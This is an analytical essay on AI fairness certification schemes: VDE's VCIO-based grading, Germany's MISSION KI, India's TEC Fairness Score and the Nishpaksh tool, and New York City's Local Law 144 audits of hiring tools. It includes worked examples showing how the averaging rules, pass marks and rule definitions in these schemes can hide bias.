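The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) describes four levels, whose initials give the method its name, VCIO.

- **Values** are general ethical concerns, such as justice.
- **Criteria** define what fulfils or violates a value. One criterion for justice is the detection and prevention of bias.
- **Indicators** are signs that a criterion holds, since nobody can usually see this directly. The group writes them as questions, such as "Is there an external investigation of error sources?"
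- **Observables** are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. For this question, the best answer is that an independent institution investigates. Below it come a trade association, an internal department and the development team itself, and the worst answer is that nobody does.

The group's criteria are too broad to audit directly. Without the indicators and observables, an assessor could not decide from evidence whether a system meets "participatory procedures", another criterion for justice.

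The 2020 table for justice has five criteria and 18 indicators. Besides bias and participation, it covers trade-offs with other goals and the working conditions of the people who label training data. The group called the table a work in progress and warned that it was not detailed enough to use in practice.

One entry shows why. The group asks whether the developer has analysed the training data for bias, and the top answer is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". Read literally, this is a bad target. In the earlier lending example, 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), equal selection rates require

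0.5 × TPR + 0.5 × FPR = 0.2 × TPR + 0.8 × FPR, and therefore TPR = FPR.

To earn the top grade, the bank would have to approve defaulters and repayers at the same rate, so its model could be no better than chance at predicting who will repay.

### One branch of the fairness tree

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), the text of VDE SPEC 90012, dropped this entry and rebuilt the table. It changed the value's name to "fairness" and gave it three criteria: fairness during development (F1, with seven indicators), working and supply-chain conditions (F2, with two) and ecological sustainability (F3, with three). The environment was a separate value in 2020.

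Two indicators under F1 deal with the choice among fairness measures. F1.4 asks whether the developer has committed itself to a definition of fairness, and F1.5 whether it has metrics to track fairness under that definition. The answers to F1.5 are, in shortened form:

| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | Several metrics that fit the chosen definition throughout the system's life, developed with the target group and marginalised people, and open to the public |
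| B | The same, but without the openness to the public |
| C | Several metrics that fit the definition throughout the system's life, developed without those groups |
| D | Several metrics |
| E | One metric |
| F | (no description) |
| G | No metric |

Suppose a bank defines fairness as equal opportunity. Before and after launch, it compares true positive rates and the average scores of repayers between men and women, but it has never discussed these measures with borrowers. The bank gets a C, and would get an A if it developed the metrics with borrowers and published them.

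These descriptions give an assessor much more guidance than the wording of the CertifAIEd scale does. Two assessors could still disagree about whether a metric fits a definition, but they could identify the point of disagreement.

However, none of the grades depends on the metrics' results. The bank could find that women who would repay get loans half as often as men who would, publish the finding and keep its A. The other indicators under F1 concern whom the developer considered, how it analysed its data and whether it justified its trade-offs. The only numerical thresholds in the fairness tables are for the share of renewable energy in the data centres used for development. A share of 99% or more earns an A or a B, and 80% earns a C.

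The 2020 group had seen this danger. It wanted requirements on both the system itself and the process of building it, because a pure process approach may invite "fig leaf behaviour" from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The method also allows observables about the system itself. *REBAR* (2026), a readiness benchmark for autonomous systems, uses a four-level breakdown inspired by VCIO, with observables measured in tests and simulations, such as whether the system detected a specific vehicle. A fairness table could likewise include measured error rates.

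### What the average hides

To combine grades, Hauschke and Hildebrandt convert the letters to penalty points, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. An assessor averages the indicators to get a grade for each criterion, then averages the criteria to get a grade for the value:

criterion score = sum of indicator scores ÷ number of indicators that apply

value score = sum of criterion scores ÷ number of criteria

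Each average is rounded to a whole number and turned back into a letter. For example, an A (0) and a B (1) average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, a B.

Suppose a developer earns an A on five of the seven indicators under F1 and a B on its data analysis, but gets a G on F1.5 because it has no fairness metric. Its points add up to 7, an average of 1 across the seven indicators, so it gets a B for fairness during development.

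The second round of averaging can hide even more. Compare two lending models:

| Fairness criterion | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1. Fairness during development | G (6) | A (0) |
| F2. Working and supply-chain conditions | A (0) | A (0) |
| F3. Ecological sustainability | A (0) | G (6) |
| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Grade for fairness | C | C |

The developer of Model 1 did nothing about bias but uses clean power. The developer of Model 2 did everything the specification asks about bias but uses less than 20% renewable energy, has no report on its energy use and does not know where its electronic waste goes. Both models get the same fairness grade, although the difference would matter a great deal to a rejected applicant.

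Equal weights for the criteria also produce very unequal weights for the indicators. Each of the seven indicators under F1 contributes about a twenty-first of the fairness grade, before rounding, while the F2 indicator on supply-chain monitoring contributes a sixth. If the developer uses no outside workers to label data, it can skip the other F2 indicator. Supply-chain monitoring then counts for a third of the grade, seven times as much as having fairness metrics. Hauschke and Hildebrandt justify the equal weights only by stating that the criteria all have the same significance.

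The AI Ethics Impact Group had recommended a different rule. It regarded all the indicators as necessary conditions, so a good result on one could not compensate for a bad result on another. Checking for bias, for instance, does no good if the developer then leaves the bias in place. The group compared averaging to school marks, where a B in one test makes up for a D in another, and preferred the approach used for water quality, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. It admitted that minimum levels give developers little reason to improve any indicator beyond the minimum, and suggested adding a plus sign to the grade for those that do.

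Hauschke and Hildebrandt give no reason for choosing averages instead. They provide a partial safeguard, the negative anchor, an indicator so important that a G on it means a G for the whole criterion. But they don't mark any indicator in their tables as one. Even if F1.5 were a negative anchor, the developer without metrics could still get a C for fairness, like Model 1, because anchors have no effect when the criteria are averaged. The only anchor they mark is a positive one, under privacy. A developer that can justify its claim that its dataset contains no personal data gets an A for the whole criterion on protecting such data.

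### Which grade is good enough

The specification sets no pass mark. Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the project, told the association's magazine, VDE (2022), that his team had modelled the ethics label on the energy labels for household appliances. Neither label forbids anyone to buy a low-rated product. A buyer might accept a D for transparency in exchange for an A for privacy, and the separate grades make that choice visible.

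Under the 2020 proposal, a model would carry the same grades wherever it was used, and regulators would decide what grades each use required. A tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend would have the same label in a parole hearing as in planning support after release, but regulators could require better grades for the parole hearing.

The group adopted a matrix by Krafft and Zweig that sorts uses by risk along two dimensions. The first is how much harm the system could do, which includes its effect on fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the effect on society as a whole. The second is how dependent people are on the decision. They are less dependent if a human reviews the system's output, or if they can switch providers or challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm would therefore rank as low risk when it advertises clothes and high risk when it controls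 access to medicines.

The matrix has five classes. Systems in class 0, where the group expected most to fall, need no label. Requirements increase from class 1 to class 3, and class 4 covers uses for which the group would prohibit AI altogether, such as autonomous weapons. For example, the group suggested that a class 2 system might need at least a B for every value.

That condition would exclude both lending models above, but a similar one set at C would admit both on fairness. A minimum for the value can't correct for a problem that averaging has hidden, so a regulator that wanted to exclude Model 1 would have to set a minimum for F1 or for particular indicators.

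Hauschke and Hildebrandt left the matrix out. Their description is independent of risk, and companies, users and public bodies can set minimum levels if they want them. They also don't specify who should assign the grades. The 2020 group tentatively suggested that grades A to D would need an independent assessment, while a manufacturer could declare an E, F or G itself. Without such a rule, developers can grade themselves, which makes the result a self-assessment rather than a certificate.

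### Where judgement comes back in

The 2020 report holds that a "normative load" runs through all four levels of the tree. It says nobody can deduce criteria from values, or indicators from criteria, and denies that the tree turns ethics into facts.

They illustrate this with a lake. Everyone may agree that it should be sustainable and that this means good water quality. But people who drink from the lake want a low phosphate level, while people who fish in it want a higher one because the fish need it. Phosphate is easy to measure, but deciding which level deserves an A requires choosing between the two groups' interests.

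For fairness, the equivalent choice comes at F1.4, where the developer selects a definition. Since one definition usually rules out another, two lenders can both earn an A while measuring fairness in incompatible ways. Their grades reflect how thoroughly each followed its own definition, so they can't be used to tell which lender treats people more equally.

The label therefore improves comparability mostly at the level of individual indicators. A buyer who sees that one supplier has a C on F1.5 and another has an E learns something definite about both. A label that combines more grades depends more on decisions about weights and headings that the buyer never sees. Publishing all twelve fairness grades beside the combined letter would help, but the label would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

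The 2020 report addresses the problem of judgement by having stakeholders negotiate the indicators and the levels, and it proposes that European standards committees bring them together. This is reasonable, but it makes the label's quality depend on who takes part, and the drafting of the specification fell well short of the proposal. Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated the project. Of the 17 experts in the project group, nine came from BASF, Siemens and SAP, and one from TÜV Süd, a testing company. The others came from universities, research institutes and a think tank, and several had worked on the 2020 report. No trade union, consumer association or group representing people who face discrimination appears on the list. VDE published no draft for comment, and its rules for such specifications do not require all potential stakeholders to participate. A developer that chose its fairness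 definition this way could not get an A on F1.4, which requires collaboration with marginalised groups.

Critics have also questioned the values at the top of the tree. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) calls it a weak spot that readers do not learn how the group defined or identified them. The group says it drew them from a meta-analysis of existing guidelines (more than 100, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung), but it does not show how. This seems a smaller problem than the weights, because few people would object to fairness or privacy as a value, and the disputes begin at the lower levels of the tree.

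### The joint specification and MISSION KI

Neither the 2020 report nor the specification describes a trial on a real product. VDE still offers SPEC 90012 in its first version, and the specification has so far mainly influenced later documents.

On 21 November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association announced a joint specification that combines VDE's text with CertifAIEd and the framework of Positive AI, a French association founded by companies. The French research institute IRT SystemX also took part. The specification grades systems on six principles, including "diversity, non-discrimination, and fairness". The partners meant it to become the basis of an AI Trust label.

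They handed it to an IEEE working group to turn into a formal standard, P8000.1. According to IEEE, the working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. The draft adds a score for accountability, bringing the total to seven, and is meant to support a rating service and a certification programme. Assessors would select criteria to suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This flexibility is sensible for a worldwide standard, but the same score could then rest on different criteria in different countries.

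Germany's government adopted the method through MISSION KI, a programme run by acatech, the national academy of engineering. In November 2023, acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023) announced a consortium to develop quality standards as the basis for a voluntary German AI quality label. Two years later, the consortium presented a voluntary standard and an online testing portal. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists the consortium's partners as PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

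The standard restores the minimum levels that SPEC 90012 had left out. According to OECD's *MISSION KI*, a company first rates its application's need for protection on each point as high, moderate or low. It then grades the system from A to D, using a VCIO catalogue that draws partly on SPEC 90012. Each criterion must reach the level that matches its protection need, so a high need for non-discrimination would require an A. The system either passes or fails, and the result lapses if the developer significantly changes the system or its purpose.

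The company does all this itself, and outside validation is optional. It therefore sets its own pass mark when it rates its protection needs. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers workshops and continuous support for a fee, after which VDE and the client document the results together. This consulting is separate from the independent audits and quality seal that VDE advertises under the name AIQ. The OECD's catalogue entry lists no use cases yet.

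MISSION KI also covers only systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. A bank could not use it for a model that scores individual borrowers, because the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk.

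## India's fairness score: certifying a system with a single number

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the government body that writes the country's telecoms standards, published a voluntary standard in 2023 for rating the fairness of AI systems. Under the standard, an assessor combines fairness metrics into a single Fairness Score, which equals 1 for a perfectly fair system. Applicants can do well under IEEE's bias criteria and the German specification whatever their fairness metrics show, so a score that depends on those results is an advance. But the formula averages several metrics, and in the original version two of them describe the training data, which can improve while the model's decisions get worse. In the paper that introduced the score, a credit model passes even though its error rates for men and women differ more than those of the model that failed.

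### From a paper to a national standard

The score comes from the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, dated 19 January 2022, that proposed fairness certificates from a neutral authority. Avinash Agarwal, its lead author, was a TEC official. On 22 February, TEC invited suggestions for a fairness assessment that it described as voluntary (Indian Bureaucracy, *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*). The consultation closed two weeks later (Digital Policy Alert, *Framework for Fairness Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*). TEC asked how to classify AI systems, which types of bias to consider and which metrics companies already used, according to the Indian technology industry's association, nasscom (2022).

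TEC issued a draft standard that December. BSA, a lobby group for software companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, sent its objections to Agarwal, who had co-invented the score and was also the official receiving comments on it. BSA's *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment* (2023) pointed out that TEC prescribed how to score and test for bias even though it accepted that the right metric depends on context. BSA wanted companies to assess themselves, arguing that AI auditors had no professional body, established training or agreed criteria, and might misuse sensitive data. It also objected that TEC expected regulators in some sectors to require certificates from outside auditors, which would make a voluntary standard compulsory for some companies. BSA's members had an interest in avoiding outside audits, but auditors did lack agreed criteria at the time.

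The Indian association, nasscom (2023), was more favourable. It wanted uniform metrics, but warned that fairness differs between sectors and asked for worked examples from several of them. It suggested trying the draft on the government's own systems, such as Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition at airports, and the system for assessing income tax without in-person contact. It also proposed a label based on the score to better inform people affected by a system. TEC kept the score in the final standard.

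### The three steps

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe an assessment in three steps:

1. A questionnaire about the data, the model and the setting in which it operates classifies the risk of bias as high, medium or low. The answer helps to determine how much test data the assessor needs, how varied it must be and how strict the thresholds should be.
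2. The assessor chooses fairness metrics that suit the system's use, and sets a threshold for each.
3. The assessor tests the system under various scenarios and compares results across protected characteristics such as race, gender and age.

The standard applies to supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and to data in tables, such as a bank's loan records. It also includes a template for the final report.

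The 2022 paper and the standard appear to treat thresholds differently. In the paper, each metric should fall within 0.1 of its ideal value, and a system with a Fairness Score of 0.9 or more counts as fair. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene give neither figure in their summary of the standard. They write that thresholds depend on the system's use and risk, and that a score near 1 indicates minimal bias. It is therefore safest to attribute the 0.9 pass mark only to the paper. Varying the thresholds with risk is reasonable, because a biased medical tool can do more harm than a biased film recommender, but it also means that two systems rated as fair may have met different limits.

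### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

The assessor first calculates a Bias Index for each protected characteristic. This is the root mean square distance of the metrics from their ideal values:

BIᵢ = √[ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ − M′ⱼ)² ÷ n ]

Here Mᵢⱼ is the value of metric j for characteristic i, M′ⱼ is the ideal value of that metric, and n is the number of metrics. The ideal is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. Squaring prevents positive and negative gaps from cancelling and gives large gaps more weight.

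The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all m characteristics in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

FS = 1 − √[ Σᵢ BIᵢ² ÷ m ]

With only one protected characteristic, the score is simply 1 minus its Bias Index.

Agarwal and colleagues use five metrics. Two come from the training data: the difference between the groups' shares of favourable outcomes, and the ratio of those shares. The other three come from the model's decisions on test data: the gap in true positive rates, the gap in false positive rates and the average of those two gaps.

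The paper justifies the pass mark by analogy with the four-fifths rule, which it treats as a tolerance of 20%. It chooses a stricter tolerance of 10% and applies it to the Bias Index and the Fairness Score. An assessor may widen or narrow this tolerance to suit the use, but the paper favours a fixed one so that systems can be compared.

### A credit model that passes

One of the paper's experiments uses the German Credit dataset, which classifies people as good or bad credit risks. The protected characteristic is sex, and the favourable outcome is a "good" rating. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on 85% of the records and tested it on the rest. They then balanced the data so that men and women had the same share of good ratings, and trained a second model.

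| Measure | Ideal | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in favourable outcomes, training data | 0 | −0.0854 | 0 |
| Ratio of favourable outcomes, training data | 1 | 0.8816 | 1 |
| True positive gap (men minus women) | 0 | 0.0679 | −0.0890 |
| False positive gap (men minus women) | 0 | 0.1333 | 0.1670 |
| Average of the two gaps (women minus men) | 0 | −0.1006 | −0.0390 |
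| Bias Index | 0 | 0.1037 | 0.0864 |
| Fairness Score | 1 | 0.8963 (fail) | 0.9136 (pass) |

The Bias Indexes work out as follows:

original: √[(0.0854² + 0.1184² + 0.0679² + 0.1333² + 0.1006²) ÷ 5] = 0.1037

balanced: √[(0² + 0² + 0.0890² + 0.1670² + 0.0390²) ÷ 5] = 0.0864

The second model passes, but both of its error gaps are larger. Among people who were bad risks, men got a good rating 13.3 percentage points more often than women under the first model and 16.7 points more often under the second. Among people who were good risks, the first model favored men by 6.8 points, and the second favored women by 8.9 points.

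The score rises mainly because the two training-data metrics reach their ideal values, 0 for the difference and 1 for the ratio. Balancing the data guarantees this, because it equalizes the shares that the metrics compare. Both metrics would have these values even if the model trained on the data rated people at random.

Averaging the two error gaps also helps the second model pass. In the first model both gaps favour men, so they add up. Each gap is larger in the second model, but they have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the average is smaller. The formula squares the gaps only after averaging them, which doesn't prevent the cancellation. If the paper had averaged the absolute values of the gaps, the second model would have scored 0.898 and failed.

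With only the three metrics that describe decisions, the score falls from 0.896 to 0.888. Developers may refuse to share their training data, in which case the paper's procedure allows the certifier to skip the training-data checks and record the omission on the certificate. With the same test results, the second model would therefore pass only if its developer disclosed the data.

The procedure includes a check that would catch the problem. Before calculating the score, the certifier compares each metric with the ±0.1 band, and the second model's false positive gap of 0.1670 is well outside it. But the certifier then decides "based on the above observations", and the procedure has no rule for a system that has a passing score but fails on one of its metrics. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that balancing addressed the gender bias.

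The example exposes a flaw in the formula, but it is weak evidence that balancing made the model less fair. The standard version of the dataset has only 1,000 records, so the first test set probably contained about 150 people, and far fewer women who were bad risks. The paper gives no margins of error. The second test set also appears to come from the balanced data, so the two models may have been tested on different mixes of applicants.

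### What the pass mark allows

If every metric is within 0.1 of its ideal, the Fairness Score must be at least 0.9. The reverse is not true. Suppose a bank has perfectly balanced training data and equal false positive rates, but approves 90% of the men who would repay and only 70% of the women. The true positive gap is 0.2 and the average of the two gaps is 0.1, so

FS = 1 − √[(0.2² + 0.1²) ÷ 5] = 0.9.

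The bank passes with a gap twice as wide as the band allows.

Averaging over protected characteristics permits even larger gaps. In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues predicted incomes from American census records, with race, gender and marital status as the protected characteristics. After they balanced the data for marital status, the Bias Indexes were 0.165 for race, 0.069 for gender and 0.063 for marital status. The score was 0.891, just short of a pass. Adding a fourth characteristic for which the model showed no bias would have raised the score to about 0.906, enough to pass, although the model's decisions and its Bias Index for race would have stayed the same. Agarwal and colleagues ask who should decide which characteristics count, and warn that someone could manipulate the choice of privileged and unprivileged groups, but they leave both problems to later research.

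A model can also fail when its error rates differ little between groups. In the paper's insurance example, about 10% of women and 14% of men in the training data were interested in buying vehicle insurance. The difference is only 0.034, but the ratio is 0.75, because a small difference produces a low ratio when the outcome is rare. The model's error gaps were all below 0.012, but it failed with a score of 0.888, largely because of that one ratio. The second credit model scored better, although its false positive gap was about 17 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues report no significant gender bias in the insurance case despite the failing score, so they did not follow their own pass mark.

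The training-data metrics can even make a pass impossible. In the earlier lending example, 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay. Training data that reflects these rates has a difference of −0.3 and a ratio of 0.4. A perfect predictor has no error gaps, so its score is

FS = 1 − √[(0.3² + 0.6²) ÷ 5] = 0.7.

No model trained on those records could score higher, however fair its decisions. To reach 0.9, the bank would have to alter the data or choose other metrics, which the procedure permits. Altering the data may be right if old records reflect discrimination. But according to the paper itself, groups can differ for legitimate reasons, as women and men do in breast cancer rates.

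### The case for a single number

Organisations that buy AI often lack the skill to interpret five metrics for each of several characteristics, and suppliers may each report different metrics. Agarwal and colleagues want a common scale on which buyers can compare systems, and Agarwal, Kumar and Nene add that people can take in one score "at a glance". A fixed formula also limits assessors' discretion, so two assessors with the same data, metrics and characteristics will get the same score. Under the CertifAIEd scale or the German grades, they might not.

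Fairness scores can be compared only if they use the same metrics. Agarwal and colleagues write that the score can compare systems even if different metrics went into it, but their own credit model scores 0.914 on five metrics and 0.888 on three. The score also has no direct meaning for an applicant, because it does not describe anyone's chances of getting a loan. A false positive gap of 0.167, by contrast, means that bad risks in one group get loans 16.7 percentage points more often than bad risks in another.

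The Bias Index is more useful because it at least shows which characteristic has a problem. However, the paper tests characteristics one at a time, on the grounds that testing combinations is difficult. A model could treat women and members of a disadvantaged caste fairly on average while treating women of that caste badly, and neither index would reveal it.

A certifier could keep the summary and avoid most of these problems by calculating it only from decisions and requiring every metric to stay within its band. This would resemble the minimum levels that the German group recommended in 2020. More systems would fail, however, because fairness measures conflict when groups have different base rates. The certifier would then have to decide which metrics matter most for a particular use, which is easy to avoid when the metrics are averaged.

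### Nishpaksh and its moving reference point

For more than two years after TEC published the standard, organisations had few practical tools for applying it. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presented an open-source program to do this, named after the Hindi word for "impartial". The university IIIT-Delhi developed the program in association with TEC, with funding from the government programme IndiaAI.

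The user first answers a questionnaire about seven areas, including training data, deployment and human oversight, and rates each from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk). The user then selects metrics and thresholds. The program calculates the results and compiles a report that follows TEC's template. It also gives 95% confidence intervals, which would have been useful in the German Credit example.

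In the 2022 Bias Index formula, M′ⱼ is a metric's ideal value. Prakash and colleagues redefine it as the metric's value for a baseline model they consider fair. The baseline therefore always scores 1, however unequal its results. A model that treats groups more equally than the baseline loses points, because any difference from the baseline lowers the score.

The paper's test shows how much this matters. Prakash and colleagues trained three models on data from COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. They trained the baseline under a constraint meant to equalise selection rates. They trained the other two without it, using race-sensitive features in one and gender-related features in the other.

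| Metric (ideal value 0) | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Ratio of selection rates, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| True positive gap | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average of true and false positive gaps | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

The baseline is further from the ideal than the race-bias model on all five metrics, although Prakash and colleagues describe the baseline as the closest to ideal. They report no Bias Indexes or Fairness Scores, but the table contains enough data to calculate them. Under the 2022 formula, the baseline would score about 0.62 and the race-bias model about 0.82. Using the baseline as the reference would give it a score of 1 and the race-bias model about 0.80, which reverses the ranking.

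There may be an innocent explanation, such as swapped columns. Prakash and colleagues also do not state whether the baseline's figures compare races or sexes. If they compare sexes, they are not directly comparable with the race-bias model's figures. The last row contains a separate error. The paper defines equalized odds as the sum of the sizes of the two error gaps, which must be at least twice the size of their average, but the table gives the sum and the average the same size. Correcting this would change the scores above by less than 0.03.

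A baseline helps a developer see whether a new version is better than the last one. It is a poor reference for a certificate, because the applicant could choose a biased baseline and score well with a system that resembles it. If the software follows the published formula, TEC should restore the ideal values before anyone uses the software to certify a system.

### Extending the score to images, text and generative AI

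The standard covers only tabular data, so it excludes most of the AI that people now use directly, including chatbots. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending the standard to images, text and large language models.

For images, an assessor could record visible attributes such as age and gender in a table and check whether each group is properly represented. The assessor could also train a model on one dataset and test it on others, since a sharp drop in performance may reveal a bias specific to the first dataset. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a prediction, can show whether a model relies on irrelevant features.

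Many of the text tests examine word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Words with related meanings have similar numbers, so an assessor can measure whether "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she". A simpler test swaps the gendered words in a set of sentences and checks whether the model performs equally well on both versions. For language models, the proposal adds tests of what the model writes, such as whether it describes some groups more negatively than others. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene cite research in which ChatGPT associated leadership more strongly with men when writing recommendation letters.

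Tests of a model's output suit commercial chatbots best, since an outside assessor usually cannot inspect their embeddings. These tests are also closer to what users experience. But the proposal does not explain how any of these results would enter the Bias Index. A difference in tone between two letters has no natural scale on which 0.1 is an acceptable gap, and the result depends heavily on which prompts the assessor chooses. IIIT-Delhi says Nishpaksh currently supports only supervised models and tabular data, with other types planned.

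The score has begun to spread beyond tabular data. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that a draft from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, lists the Fairness Score and Bias Index among the metrics for evaluating voice chatbots. TEC is also preparing a similar standard on the robustness of AI in telecom networks.

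### No known certificate so far

There is no public record of a certificate issued under the standard. In September 2025, Agarwal and Nene described certification in India as "evolving". Certificates based on the standard and Nishpaksh were under discussion, and there were proposals for leading universities to set up laboratories for voluntary assessments of systems. Agarwal and Nene expected universities to have fewer commercial conflicts of interest than other auditors, but thought the plan might need government support.

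Universities may well be more independent of applicants than a firm that depends on audit fees, but they would not necessarily be independent of the scheme. According to OpenGov Asia, IIIT-Delhi built the tool under an agreement with TEC that also covers a certification framework. If IIIT-Delhi became an auditor, it would use its own software to apply its partner's standard, and would have some reason to overlook faults in both.

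Use of the tool also seems to be low. In late 2026, the government's AI catalogue, AIKosh, showed 1,100 views and four downloads of Nishpaksh. These figures undercount its users, because the code is also on GitHub, but they are not evidence that many companies are preparing for certification.

Pressure to obtain a Fairness Score may come from the telecoms regulator, TRAI. On 30 October 2026 it published draft guidelines under which operators would classify their AI systems by risk, adopt board-approved AI policies and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026). The guidelines are meant to apply national principles that include fairness and equity, and TRAI took comments until 27 November, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks*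 (2026). If the final version accepts a Fairness Score as evidence of fairness, operators will have a reason to obtain one, and the choice of metrics and pass mark will matter much more than it does now.

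## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the tools' results for applicants of different sexes and races. The law requires a single metric, reported for each group, and sets no pass mark, whereas India's standard combines several metrics into one score with a pass mark. Employers must publish the results but do not have to act on them. Few employers have published any, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. Most of the published audits lack the sex or race of some applicants, sometimes of so many that the reported figures mean little.

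### Who must commission an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit results and the date it will start using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool's use and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for an alternative process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

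The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office. It covers tools that only decide who gets an interview, because screening counts as an employment decision, but not tools that search for people who have not yet applied.

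The employer is responsible for the audit, even if it rents the tool from a software company. The vendor may arrange an audit for its customers but has no duty to do so. A city can regulate local employers more easily than software companies based elsewhere. But the employer responsible for the audit often has no access to the model or its training data.

The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement, must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. DCWP does not approve auditors, and the law does not require them to be accredited.

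An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for men, for women, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each of the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women. A full audit therefore contains 23 impact ratios. The law does not require comparisons by age or disability.

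Many tools give applicants a score instead. For these the city replaced the selection rate with a scoring rate:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all people in the group

Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median makes it possible to calculate an impact ratio without knowing what score an employer requires, but it can miss differences in who gets selected. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25, but the employer would still publish a ratio of 1.

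Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has assessed real applicants. DCWP lets several employers pool their records, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. A bank could therefore rely on an audit based mostly on applicants for warehouse work, if it contributed its own records or had never used the tool before. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. DCWP lets the auditor decide what counts as significant and requires only that the summary explain where the test data came from.

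Historical records can also mix the tool's effect with a recruiter's. In the City of New York's example of a selection rate, 40 of 100 Hispanic women are "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT" (the law's abbreviation for a covered tool). If a recruiter overrode some of the tool's recommendations, the rate reflects both the tool's output and the recruiter's decisions. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs they choose and observe the outputs. They can then attribute the results to the system itself. Local Law 144 does not require employers or vendors to provide this access.

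DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit finds. In a worked example in the rules, an imaginary employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratios are 0.58 for white applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, all far below the four-fifths threshold. The city presents these results only as an example of a properly conducted audit. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

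### How rulemaking narrowed the law

The law as the council passed it covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP then had to define those words. It published a draft in September 2022 and another that December, and adopted the final rules in April 2023. Under these rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer

- relies on the tool's output alone,
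- gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and a written test 30%. The law covers the tool because it has the largest weight. If the employer merges the interview and the test into one "human assessment" worth 60%, the tool no longer has the largest weight, although every applicant's total stays the same. The rules do not define "criterion", so the employer can decide how to count the criteria. In the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one member of the public raised a related problem, asking about a score based 90% on interviews and 10% on machine learning. The final rules do not cover such a tool.

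For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts who worked with the law in its first months. They attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying and report that most companies came to consider their tools exempt. The final rules did broaden the definition of machine learning and similar techniques, but a computer must still determine at least some of the inputs and their weights. The law therefore doesn't cover a formula whose weights a manager set by hand, even if the manager chose them in order to discriminate.

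The definition depends largely on how an employer uses a tool. Two employers can use the same model, and only the one that gives it more weight needs an audit. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives the model.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices as job seekers might, for a study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes per employer, checking its website and its profiles on two job sites. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report, a rate only slightly higher than for the full group.

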